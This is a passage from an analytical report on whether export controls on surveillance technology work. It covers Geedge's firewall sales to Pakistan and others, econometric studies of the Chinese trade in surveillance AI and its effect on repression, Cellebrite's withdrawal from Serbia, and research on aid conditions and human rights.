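Amnesty International's *Pakistan* names Niagara Networks and the French company Thales among the suppliers of components for the Geedge system. Western governments might therefore still have been able to stop the replacement by controlling its parts, but the details cast doubt on this.

Niagara's devices were already in Pakistan, so a new export rule would not have affected them. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* lists them as part of the first system, and the leaked files describe Geedge reusing them. Niagara told Reuters that it follows US export rules, does not know who the end-users are, and sells only equipment for copying and combining network traffic. Banks and hospitals buy the same devices, so a licensing office would have had trouble telling a harmful order from an ordinary one, particularly if a local distributor had placed it.

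The Thales component is Sentinel, licensing software that lets a company disable its product when a customer's subscription runs out. Amnesty International says Geedge's machines won't operate without it. Thales replied that Geedge's software does not rely on Sentinel to function. These statements could both be true if Geedge set up its product to check for a valid licence that the inspection software does not otherwise need. In that case Geedge could write its own licence check, and losing Sentinel would affect its ability to enforce subscriptions more than Pakistan's ability to censor.

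Most of the databases and data-processing tools that Tong and Cai list in Geedge's product are open-source programs that anyone can download for free. The servers came through a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned electronics group. Geedge therefore seems much less exposed to an American blacklist than Sandvine was, although its servers may well contain foreign processors.

Pakistan also kept its separate system for intercepting phone calls and messages, and whatever pressure drove Sandvine out did not extend to that system's suppliers. Amnesty International traced the software to the German company Utimaco and the monitoring centres to Datafusion, a company in the United Arab Emirates, with shipments recorded from 2014 to 2024. Datafusion is a successor to the Nokia Siemens business whose technology was used in Bahrain, and its current owners include executives from the former Amesys. The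 German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences.

### Geedge's other customers

The leaked files also cover Ethiopia, Myanmar, a country identified only as A24, and Kazakhstan, which was Geedge's first foreign customer. Geedge's codes for Ethiopia and Myanmar are E21 and M22, so the name of the unidentified country probably begins with A. Tong and Cai found job advertisements for staff willing to spend three to six months in countries such as Pakistan, Malaysia, Bahrain, Algeria and India.

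Geedge supplied the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology they had not had before, according to The Globe and Mail. It began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region. It began in Myanmar in 2023, two years after the military coup, and helped the junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. A Justice For Myanmar report identifies 13 telecommunications companies integral to the system in Myanmar.

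Only one of Geedge's four known foreign customers clearly used it to replace a Western supplier. The other three suggest a different weakness in export controls, which is that Western officials have nothing to cut off if a government has no Western firewall. Restrictions may still have influenced Myanmar's junta, which had an obvious reason to ask a Chinese company because European companies are barred from supplying it with monitoring equipment. But showing this would require evidence that the generals had wanted a European system, and it is at least as plausible that they preferred the Chinese one.

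### Where replacement is slower or worse

A seller's files can show which buyers replaced a lost supplier, but they are unlikely to include buyers who tried and failed. A security service that couldn't find another supplier also has no reason to announce it. Geedge's customer list is therefore not evidence of how often buyers find replacements.

A lack of money can delay a purchase even when a seller is available. Pakistan approved its firewall project in 2019 but lacked the funds to carry it out at the time, according to media reports cited by Amnesty International and Dawn. It eventually diverted money from other uses to pay for it. A poorer government, or one with a stricter finance ministry, might have waited longer.

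Buyers who lose a supplier are more likely to suffer a lasting loss of spyware than of a firewall, because spyware constantly needs new flaws to exploit, while a firewall can use much of the same equipment for years. The interruption to Predator in 2024 was only temporary, but because of this difference, Pakistan's experience with its firewall still may not apply to the spyware market.

Even a good replacement can become less effective over time. Ablove and colleagues hope that their analysis of Geedge's code will help developers of VPNs and similar tools get past its firewall. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* raises the concern that other governments will try to copy the leaked software and build their own firewalls. That seems a smaller danger for now, because governments that buy a ready-made firewall usually do so because they lack the engineers to build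 and maintain one, and old source code comes without updates.

### Trade in surveillance AI

Firewalls are only part of the market, and one country's experience may be unusual. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a much broader study by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, finds that autocracies import Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest. Its 2025 version covers deals from 2008 to 2021.

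The economists started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance and confirmed that 313 of them described an actual international deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in that report, and of other surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and research assistants checked them. This produced 1,636 deals in total. For most of the analysis, the economists kept only the 100 largest economies, which left 1,488 deals.

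China made 238 of these deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57 countries. The count includes sales to private companies as well as governments, because companies often act as state contractors. The technology is mostly facial recognition, but the examples include a German company's security equipment for a bridge in China and an Israeli company's digital investigation tools for Brazil's federal police. The authors found a price for only about 5 per cent of the deals. Among those, the typical Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the typical contract from elsewhere was worth $21.5 million.

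China exports a great deal of everything, so a high count alone would mean little. The economists therefore looked for a comparative advantage, meaning that China does better in surveillance AI than its exports of other advanced goods would predict. They took 16 categories of such goods from UN trade statistics, and recorded whether each country had sold each category to each other country. Then they estimated

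trade = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls

Here "trade" is 1 if the exporter sold that technology to that importer and 0 if it did not. "China" is 1 for Chinese exports, and "AI" is 1 for surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. The estimate of β₁, China's lead over other exporters in the ordinary advanced goods, is minus 2.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate of β₃, China's extra lead in surveillance AI, is 47.4 points.

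That figure is very large, partly because most of the other exporters sell little or no surveillance AI. The United States had the second-highest figure on the same measure, more than 10 points below China's. Comparing company announcements with customs records is also somewhat risky. American companies might keep quiet about sales to autocracies, but the results were very similar without the United States.

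Countries counted as autocracies or weak democracies if they scored below 7 on the Polity scale, a standard rating of how democratic a government is that runs from –10 to 10. These countries were only about 3 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI than their imports of other advanced goods would suggest. The difference was 22 points for Chinese exports alone, and there was no such difference for American exports. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests that aid doesn't explain the pattern.

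Autocracies and weak democracies in the sample made an average of 8.5 import deals each, of which 2.2 were with China, 0.8 with the United States and 5.5, nearly two-thirds, with other countries. China leads the market, but most of these deals were with countries whose governments could in principle have required an export licence.

To test the link with unrest, the authors counted protests, violence and similar events in each country and year, using a database of news reports. They compared each country with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as wealth or friendship with China. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the chance that it imported surveillance AI from China that year was 7.3 percentage points higher, or 9.7 points with controls for national trends, trade and the size of the economy. Both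 estimates are fairly imprecise, and the first falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But imports did not rise before the unrest, and there was no similar pattern in mature democracies, in American surveillance AI or in China's other advanced exports, although there was one in Chinese arms sales.

### What the trade study can establish about substitution

These results are good evidence that governments want more surveillance AI when they feel threatened, and that China is ready to supply it. They don't show a buyer losing one supplier and finding another, because the data include no refused licences or cancelled contracts. A country that bought Chinese cameras during a wave of protests may have been unable to buy American ones, or may never have tried. It may also have preferred the Chinese product because police in China had already used it against protests,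 which the authors consider plausible.

They come closest to testing for substitution in a check on voluntary bans. Three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced limits on whom they would sell to, starting with Microsoft in 2018. If those bans had pushed autocracies towards China, the Chinese tilt should have been absent or much weaker before then. In deals made before 2018, the tilt was 17 points, compared with 22 over the whole period. American exports also leaned more towards mature democracies in those earlier years than over the whole period. They conclude that American restrictions do not drive the pattern.

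That is probably right about the overall pattern, since China was selling to these governments before the bans, but it doesn't rule out some substitution afterwards. The check discards more than half the deals, and the difference between 17 and 22 points is well within the margin of error. Three companies' promises are also a weak stand-in for an industry-wide licensing system.

A government that wants more control can use surveillance technology from more than one supplier. The same researchers found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest also saw a greater decline in the quality of their elections. They found a similar but less certain relationship for imports from the United States. They do not claim that the technology caused the decline, and suggest that the imports and the decline were both part of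 a government's effort to gain more control.

Sandvine's departures from dozens of countries could provide better evidence if researchers learned which countries it left and what those governments bought afterwards. The obvious comparison is with the countries where Sandvine stayed, but these were mostly democracies, which differ from the others in many ways.

### How enforcement and replacement combine

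A simple calculation can help to show why partial controls may achieve so little. Suppose that states with export controls supply a share *s* of the surveillance capability that a group of governments would otherwise buy. Officials stop a fraction *e* of those sales. The buyers replace a fraction *r* of what they lost, and the replacements work *q* times as well as the originals. The controls first remove *s* × *e*, and then the buyers recover *s* × *e* × *r* × *q*, so capability falls by

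*s* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *q*)

The numbers in this table are made up for illustration, and *s* is 0.5 throughout.

| Case | Sales stopped (*e*) | Stopped sales replaced (*r*) | Relative quality (*q*) | Fall in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement, easy replacement | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.2% |
| Full enforcement, easy replacement | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14% |
| Weak enforcement, no replacement | 0.3 | 0 | – | 15% |
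| Full enforcement, no replacement | 1 | 0 | – | 50% |
| Weak enforcement, poor replacements | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9% |

Perfect enforcement adds about 10 percentage points in this example, and so does preventing all replacement. Doing both adds nearly 46, because buyers then can't replace any of the stopped sales. Supporters of restriction can therefore be right that governments enforce the rules too weakly, while sceptics are right that stricter enforcement alone would disappoint. In the last row, the loss more than doubles even though buyers still replace 80 per cent of the stopped sales, which gives some support to Feldstein and Kot's view that forcing buyers to accept an inferior product is worthwhile.

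Treating Sandvine as the only supplier for Pakistan's firewall makes *s*, *e* and *r* all equal to 1, so the fall in capability is 1 − *q*. If Geedge's system was better than what Sandvine would have provided, *q* is above 1 and the fall is negative, meaning the government gained more capability than it would otherwise have had. For facial recognition, *e* is close to zero because most states don't require a licence, so the fall is close to zero whatever China does. Controls have the best chance of a large effect on spyware, since most of its known makers are in states that could control them and good replacements are scarce.

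The formula treats enforcement and replacement as independent, which they probably aren't. The more sales Western governments stop, the more customers and money other suppliers have to improve their products, so both *r* and *q* may rise over time. The formula also leaves out delay. If a government spends eight months without a working system and then buys an equally good one, the formula shows no loss, although those eight months can matter to an opposition party or a journalist protecting a source.

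## Whether losing a surveillance tool reduces repression

A government's surveillance capability matters to the people being watched only if it affects what the government does to them. Nearly all the good research on this effect covers police forces and governments that gained a surveillance system rather than lost one, so conclusions about export controls mostly have to assume that losing a system has the opposite effect of gaining one.

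### Why buyers look more repressive

A government that expects trouble may buy cameras, hire police and jail opposition leaders in the same year. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies import more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, so simply comparing repression in buyers and non-buyers will make the technology look more harmful than it is.

Suppose ten governments are planning a crackdown and ten are not. Each government planning a crackdown jails 100 more people than the year before, whether or not it buys new equipment, and the others jail no more than usual. Eight of the ten planning a crackdown buy a facial recognition system, and so do two of the others. The ten buyers then jail an average of 80 more people, and the ten non-buyers an average of 20 more. The buyers' increase is four times as large, even though the equipment had no effect on how many people any government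 jailed.

To avoid this problem, researchers need to study purchases or protests whose causes were unrelated to the government's plans. The three best studies each use a different source of such events.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses variation in the weather to study the relationship between unrest and police purchases of facial recognition in China. It matches nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial recognition companies, and identifies 28,023 contracts between these companies and police or other public security bodies. It also takes 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

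Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest, which is the selection problem again. So the economists asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more of the technology. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather, and no police chief controls it. A statistical procedure picked out the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then estimated, for each prefecture (an area between a province and a county) and each quarter,

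unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + controls

Here "AI" is the stock of police facial recognition contracts up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. All variables are in standard deviations. The estimate of β₂ is 0.92, so unrest rose with favourable weather. The estimate of β₃ is minus 0.23, so one standard deviation more police AI removed about a quarter of that rise. AI combined with high-resolution cameras removed half or more, while cameras without AI had no effect.

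The economists acknowledge that although the weather was random, the purchases were not, so prefectures with a lot of police AI might have had more competent governments. However, facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not weaken the effect of the weather, and neither did a history of unrest. These checks are reassuring, but the estimate is somewhat imprecise. The basic version falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though versions that adjust for population pass it.

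The outcome here is unrest, not repression. People who stay at home because they expect a camera to identify them have lost a freedom, even if no one is arrested. A police force that lost its software might face more protests and respond with more arrests, and anyone who counted only arrests would conclude that the export control had made matters worse.

### More prisoners and less welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examines repression directly. In Xu's theory, people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them, so a dictator's officials can't tell determined opponents from people who are mildly dissatisfied. They therefore spend money on welfare and public services, which keeps the moderates content and leaves the radicals isolated. Once surveillance helps officials find the radicals, arresting those few people costs less than keeping everyone content.

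Dragu and Lupu (2023) reach a similar conclusion with a game-theoretic model in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. In their model, technology can strengthen autocrats even though it also helps protesters, because it makes it easier for the regime to act before a protest starts.

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China introduced in stages. The first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures had finished it by 2005, and about 280 had not. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups and found that counties in the early prefectures spent 3.6 to 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts afterwards. The two figures come from methods that tend to err in opposite directions, so Xu treats them as lower and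 upper bounds.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu used human rights groups' lists of detainees to count 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, an average of 0.13 per county per year. The cameras added about 0.1 detentions per county per year, or one for every ten counties, which is a small number of people but a large proportional increase. Without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest, the estimate is between 0.04 and 0.11.

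This second comparison is more convincing because the ministry spread the pilot counties fairly evenly across the provinces, and past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. By contrast, Xu identified the 40 early prefectures from awards for excellent work on the project, and police bureaus that win such awards may be keener in other ways too.

Welfare spending grew in the counties with surveillance, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, while security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more. Hospital beds and farm output also lagged slightly. This may be the most encouraging result in the literature for supporters of export controls, because it suggests that a government unable to find its opponents has to treat the whole population better. However, the evidence comes from counties that gained surveillance, and welfare budgets might not recover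 in counties that lost it.

The difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the active dissidents or that people may have learned to hide, but could not tell which explanation was right. If the first is right, removing the cameras in 2017 would have come too late for the people already in prison.

### Huawei in autocracies and democracies

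China has an unusually capable police state, so a similar surveillance system may do much less elsewhere. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, covers 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. About 90 per cent of the money went to communications, which includes ordinary telephone networks as well as surveillance equipment.

For each recipient, they used countries without a Huawei project to predict how digital repression would have developed without the project. They fitted the prediction to the recipient's record for at least five years before the project, and treated the later gap between predicted and actual repression as the project's effect. The measures of repression are expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on many aspects of democracy. This table gives the estimates for transfers of at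 least $1 million.

| Outcome | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking of websites | +0.40 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Monitoring of social media | +0.40 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Arrests for online posts | +0.21 | −0.18 (not significant) |

On the website-blocking scale, the average autocracy scores 0.94 and the average democracy minus 1.28. Carter and Carter calculate that Huawei projects shifted autocracies' scores by 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between the two groups on the first three measures, and by about 10 per cent on arrests. The effects generally took a year or two to appear and then lasted.

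They found no clear effect in democracies, which they credit to courts, free media and organised citizens. In Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects, the president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. But the estimate for social media monitoring in democracies is half the size of the one for autocracies and quite imprecise, so the true effect could easily be the same in both. Monitoring is also the easiest of the four to hide from a court or a newspaper.

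Selection is less of a worry here than with facial recognition. Huawei's projects went mainly to populous, poorer countries that already received Chinese aid, and autocracies were no more likely to get them once Carter and Carter controlled for other differences. The use of expert ratings is a bigger weakness, because an expert who knows that a country has bought Chinese equipment may rate it lower for that reason. Carter and Carter found that ratings did not worsen after countries received Chinese aid or weapons. This addresses the concern that experts are suspicious of China in general, but an expert who had read newspaper stories about Huawei could still have marked a country down.

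The Africa-only version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* has similar results. Autocracies received 81 per cent of the continent's Huawei transfers and became more repressive, while human rights abuses may have fallen slightly in democracies.

### Results that don't fit

*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, found only limited support for the idea that Chinese surveillance exports reduce unrest in the countries that buy them, and some sign that protests increase in the short term. A thesis deserves less weight than the published studies. This one also measures protest, whereas Carter and Carter's main results concern what governments do. Both could be right, because a government might block more websites and jail more bloggers without reducing protest.

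The type of equipment may explain some of the disagreement. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, attributes the inconsistent findings to researchers treating digital surveillance as one thing. It separates visible cameras, which make people more careful in front of them, from tools that identify individuals so that officials can intervene. This distinction fits the finding in *AI-tocracy* that cameras had no effect without facial recognition, and it suggests that controls on identification software would do more good than controls on cameras.

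None of these studies compares Chinese equipment with Western equipment. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a research review, found little direct evidence that surveillance technology from Chinese companies has more authoritarian potential than technology from other suppliers. The Huawei results therefore give no reason to think that a European or American system would have been harmless if the same governments had used it.

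### Informers, force and older databases

Police who lose a surveillance tool still have the lists they have made and the officers they have trained. People who don't know that a system has stopped working may go on behaving as if it were watching them. But Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that in China the effect on everyday obedience fades as people get used to being monitored, so losing an old system may affect obedience less.

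The police can also go back to using people. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises an argument by the sociologist Han Zhang that information alone does not prevent protest. Somebody has to act on it, and in China that is often a local policeman or a "grid worker" responsible for a few streets. The statistical analysis in Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* suggests that more human agents, unlike more cameras, made a complaint less likely to grow into unrest, because the agents talked to the people complaining and reassured them.

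*AI-tocracy* contains some evidence that police treat software and officers as partial substitutes. Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. A force that lost the software could presumably start hiring patrol officers again. In the earlier years that Xu studied, though, surveillance and police spending rose together, so police don't always substitute one for the other.

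A control that forces a government back to informers harms the government, as well as neighbours who can no longer trust each other. East Germany's secret police needed a huge organisation, and Xu (2020) points out that such an organisation can itself threaten a dictator. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but in-person surveillance did more damage to trust and to the government's legitimacy.

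Physical force is the more worrying substitute. Xu argues that surveillance lets a dictator stop protests before they start, which reduces the need for soldiers to break them up. If so, a government that loses its tools might arrest fewer organisers in advance and shoot more demonstrators later. No study in this literature tests that directly. It would also depend on whether the army was willing to shoot, and dictators like surveillance partly because it makes them less dependent on the army.

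Older systems are a less dramatic but probably more common substitute. When a petitioner on a Chinese blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the first phase of the Golden Shield alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. This took an identity number and a database, without facial recognition. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million people who had tried to remove him from office in 2004 and circulated them through the bureaucracy in a program called Maisanta. The program was so simple that export controls would have been very unlikely to prevent its use. According to research cited by Xu, the earnings of the people listed fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

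How much a lost tool matters thus depends on what else the government has. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) argues that Chinese equipment does improve surveillance in other autocracies but doesn't give them China's capabilities, because they lack the Communist Party's organisation. Carter and Carter cite governments that bought such tools and had trouble using them. In Uganda, the police brought in Huawei engineers to help them spy on the opposition politician Bobi Wine. A government with few informers and technicians has less to fall back on, so losing a supplier's engineers could matter as much as losing the equipment.

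### What Serbia did after Cellebrite's withdrawal

The most direct test would be a case in which a supplier stopped serving an abusive police force and someone kept monitoring what the police did. Serbia comes fairly close. In December 2024, Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2024) revealed that police and intelligence officers were targeting journalists and activists with spyware and with phone forensics tools made by the Israeli company Cellebrite. In some cases they unlocked a phone with Cellebrite's product and then installed the spyware on it.

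Exposure alone did not stop Serbian police from using Cellebrite's forensic tool. On 25 December, officers detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling party rally. SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that Amnesty later found traces of the tool on the student's phone. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Serbia* mentions at least two further cases that Amnesty found after its report.

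After its own investigation, Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it was temporarily halting use of its tools by "the relevant customers", according to the statement quoted in Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025). The phrase does not specify which agencies were affected.

Two months later, Serbia's interior ministry bought more than 30 licences for Cellebrite tools. SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* recounts that journalists at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty found the purchase on the government's procurement portal. It was the fourth purchase under a four-year contract that the ministry had signed with a Belgrade dealer after a 2022 tender, and it extended the licences to mid-2026. The police held 15 licences for a portable version of Cellebrite's kit that can unlock and copy a phone on the spot.

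There may be an innocent explanation, such as Cellebrite cutting off only the units Amnesty had named, or refusing to activate licences the dealer had sold. The portal records purchases, not whether the tools worked or whose phones the police opened with them. But on the public evidence, Serbia's police did not need a new supplier, and nobody has shown that they lost a capability or changed their behaviour after Cellebrite announced its restriction. Somebody was still hacking the phones of Serbian government critics in September 2026, when Citizen Lab confirmed the Pegasus infection there.

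In *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) calls the cutoff a rare case of the company publicly dropping a customer over documented abuse, and asks why it had not done the same to others facing similar accusations. Cellebrite has also announced withdrawals from Russia, Belarus and Hong Kong. Those were larger decisions, and what the police did after them deserves the same scrutiny.

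Very few follow-ups of this kind have been published, and one case can't establish how governments usually respond. Even in Serbia, the follow-up was possible only because the ministry bought its licences through a public portal. A proper test would also need the number of phones the police opened before and after the cut-off, and the number that belonged to journalists or activists. Court files might contain some of this information, since prosecutors who use a phone's contents as evidence often have to explain how the police got them.

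## Whether aid conditions improve human rights

Aid conditions can influence how a government uses surveillance equipment it already owns, which export controls can't easily do. Few researchers have studied conditions on surveillance, so the best evidence comes from general research on aid, human rights and democracy. Most of that research measures the effect of more aid, which is not quite the same as the effect of a threat to withdraw it.

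### The bargain behind a condition

Suppose a donor gives a government $100 million a year and tells it to stop jailing journalists. The government will stop if it expects to lose more by continuing than the arrests are worth to it. It may expect to lose much less than $100 million. The donor may never find out about the arrests, or may find out and pay anyway. Another donor may replace some of the money. The donor may also cut the aid for its own reasons, even if the government does as it was told. The government complies if

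*k* × *d* × *t* × (1 − *r*) × *A* > *B*

Here *A* is what the aid is worth to the people in power, and *B* is what the forbidden conduct is worth to them. If they comply, the aid continues with probability *k*. If they violate the condition, the donor detects it with probability *d* and then carries out its threat with probability *t*. Other donors would replace a share *r* of the lost money.

With made-up values of 0.9 for *k*, 0.6 for *d*, 0.5 for *t* and 0.3 for *r*, the threat to withdraw $100 million deters only conduct worth less than about $19 million to the government. A president who thinks a free press could make him lose the next election would give up far more aid than that to restrict it. Conditions should therefore work better when compliance is merely inconvenient for leaders than when it threatens their hold on office. They should also work better against abuses that outsiders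 can see than against covert surveillance.

How much a government values aid depends on who controls it. A loan for an airport gives ministers contracts to hand out. A vaccination programme run by a charity may matter very little to them, even if it saves many more lives. Donors therefore often get the least leverage from the aid they are most reluctant to cut.

*Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an article on US aid, distinguishes a sanction from an ordinary aid cut because a sanction comes with a demand that the recipient can meet to keep its money. Researchers who count only actual cuts miss the threats that worked, since the donor then had no need to cut anything. Counting the demands that governments met would include those successes, but also some things the governments had meant to do anyway.

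### What a chance increase in EU aid did

*Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion* (Carnegie and Marinov 2017) uses a source of variation in EU aid that is unrelated to how recipients behaved. EU governments take turns holding the presidency of the Council of the EU for six months. The government that holds it from July to December chairs the meetings that settle the next year's budget, including aid. When that government is a former colonial power, its former colonies get more EU aid on average. The order of the presidencies was fixed long in advance, so the extra aid that Kenya, a former British colony, received in the year after a British presidency was close to random.

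The method has two stages:

aid = γ × colony + controls

rights = β × predicted aid + controls

Carnegie and Marinov set the variable "Colony" to 1 if the recipient's former coloniser held the presidency when the budget was made, and to 0 otherwise. In the first stage, they use it to predict how much aid a country gets because of the presidency's rotation alone. In the second, they compare that amount with the country's record over the four years after the money arrives. The controls include a separate baseline for each country and each year. They measured rights with an index from 0 to 14 that covers free speech, assembly, movement, religion, workers' rights and elections, and democracy with the Polity scale.

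One study found that extra aid improved both human rights and democracy, but only briefly. Wood (2013), in *Aid, democracy and rights*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, described the gains as meaningful in size though not overwhelming. The improvements faded once the extra aid tapered off, faster for human rights than for democracy.

The effect may fade because governments behave better while they have more aid to lose, or because EU money pays for election monitors and legal aid groups that stop work when the grants end. The study can't separate these explanations because the rotation changed the amount of aid, not the conditions attached to it.

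In a preliminary paper, *Strategy and Volatility in Foreign Aid Allocation*, Iannantuoni (2021) repeated the first stage and confirmed the average increase. She estimated that EU aid rose by about 16 per cent, or 13 per cent with further controls for trade, income and other characteristics. As a check, she looked at presidencies that ran from January to June, whose holders have little say over the budget, and found no increase.

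Results varied widely around this average. France's former colonies got more aid than other countries after both French presidencies in the data, but Britain's got less after two of the three British ones. None of these differences was statistically significant once Iannantuoni controlled for other characteristics. When she examined 109 former colonies individually, about 45 per cent got less aid after their former coloniser's presidency. She doesn't think this invalidates the method, but it means the result may describe a few countries and presidencies rather than aid in general.

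The first stage is also rather weak. Economists usually want the squared ratio of the first-stage estimate to its standard error to be at least 10. In Iannantuoni's replication, it is about 6.5 for the years Carnegie and Marinov studied, and about 4 with the further controls. A weak first stage matters because the method in effect divides the change in rights by the change in aid, so when the change in aid is small and uncertain, a little noise can produce a large estimate.

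Iannantuoni then tried a broader version of the idea, based on evidence that the country holding the EU presidency shifts the EU aid budget towards its own aid preferences. She still found an improvement on the 14-point rights index, but no significant effect on democracy or on another set of human rights scores that mainly reflects torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. So aid may do more for free speech and assembly than for protection from these abuses. That would help somewhat against surveillance, which governments often use to discourage people from speaking and meeting.

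Other studies are less encouraging. AidData's *Perceptions Matter* describes work by the World Bank economist Stephen Knack, who compared aid with changes in democracy ratings from the 1970s to 2000 and found no evidence that countries with more aid became more democratic. Like Carnegie and Marinov, Ahmed (2016) used variation in aid that recipients had not caused. It came from shifts in the party make-up of the US House of Representatives, and Ahmed concluded that American aid made political rights worse. These results may be compatible with Carnegie and Marinov's, because American aid has often gone to governments that Washington needed for other reasons, and those governments have little cause to fear losing it. *Foreign Aid for Human Rights (2026)*, a study of 121 recipients, still calls the influence of aid on human rights "largely unknown".

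### When African governments began to believe the threat

During the Cold War, a Western donor that cut off aid to an African dictator risked driving him to the Soviet Union. *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning 2004) argues that threats to withdraw aid were therefore not believable until the Soviet Union declined and collapsed. To test this, Dunning split the data from an earlier study of aid and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa into two periods. Aid was associated with more democracy only in the later period, which began in 1987.

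*Aid Is Not Oil (2015)* found a similar change in data covering a longer period, 1973 to 2010. During the Cold War, autocracies that received more aid were less likely to become democratic. Afterwards that relationship disappeared on average, but particularly strategically important autocracies could still use aid to resist change. A donor could therefore have almost no leverage over these governments, even if it had some over others.

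The timing fits Dunning's argument, but a lot else happened in Africa around 1990. Governments ran out of money, crowds demanded elections, and Eastern Europeans had just shown that one-party states could fall. *Did aid promote democracy (2015)* offers another aid-based explanation. Donors began to give more aid as technical assistance, which comes with foreign staff and closer supervision, so leaders had less money to buy support. As their patronage networks shrank, they had to concede political rights to their opponents.

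In that account, donors changed what leaders could afford, whether or not anyone believed their threats. If Dunning is right, a donor should announce its terms and stick to them, but if supervision explains the results, the donor should focus more on who handles the money.

### Which governments donors punish

A government can judge how serious a threat to cut aid is by looking at how donors have treated other governments. Nielsen (2013), in *Rewarding Human Rights?*, examined aid from 17 wealthy donors to 118 developing countries between 1981 and 2004. He scored each recipient's abuses from 0 to 8, based on the extent of torture, disappearances, extrajudicial killings and political imprisonment. He then looked at how much new aid each donor promised the following year.

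He separated economic aid, such as infrastructure and debt relief, from aid for health and education and from aid for human rights and democracy. When a recipient's score worsened by one point, donors cut economic aid by about 6 per cent but made no clear change to the other two kinds. Adding all aid together can therefore hide a sanction, because donors cut the aid that recipient governments value while still funding clinics.

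The average includes some governments that lost a lot and others that lost nothing, as these estimates from Nielsen's study show.

| Recipient's relationship with the donor | Change in economic aid when abuses worsen by one point |
|---|---|
| No military alliance | −7% |
| Military ally | Slight increase |
| Not an ally, but borders one | −14% |
| Votes with the donor on nearly every UN vote | +9% |
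| Votes with the donor about half the time | −6% |
| Votes against the donor on nearly every UN vote | −22% |

Nielsen suggests that donors may give a friendly government more aid when it turns to repression because repression signals that it is in trouble. Press coverage also seemed to matter, as recipients lost over 15 per cent of their economic aid when the New York Times reported heavily on their abuses and 6 per cent when it ignored them. The results for press coverage and for countries bordering an ally are less certain than those for allies and UN votes, because they weaken or disappear in some versions of the analysis. Donors that had ratified more human rights treaties were no more inclined to punish any recipient.

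Even governments without powerful allies lost fairly little aid. If the 6 per cent cut for each point compounds, a government whose score worsens by three points, a big deterioration, loses about 17 per cent of its economic aid from a typical donor. Nielsen does not examine whether such cuts improved how people were treated.

Sudan lost much more. It received an average of $150 million a year from the United States between 1980 and 1987. In 1988 it fell behind on its debts, which triggered a US law against further aid. A coup the next year brought in a military government that used torture and arbitrary detention, and American officials added new reasons for withholding aid over time. Congress still wanted to help people in southern Sudan, so it sent assistance through private organisations instead of the government. Sudan was still under aid sanctions more than a decade later, so losing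 the aid evidently had not persuaded its rulers to meet American demands.

The pattern extends beyond aid. *Are All Dictators Equal?* (2013), a study of American and EU sanctions meant to improve democracy and human rights, points out that some of the world's most repressive governments had never faced such sanctions, while some milder autocracies had faced them repeatedly.

### Egypt kept most of its military aid

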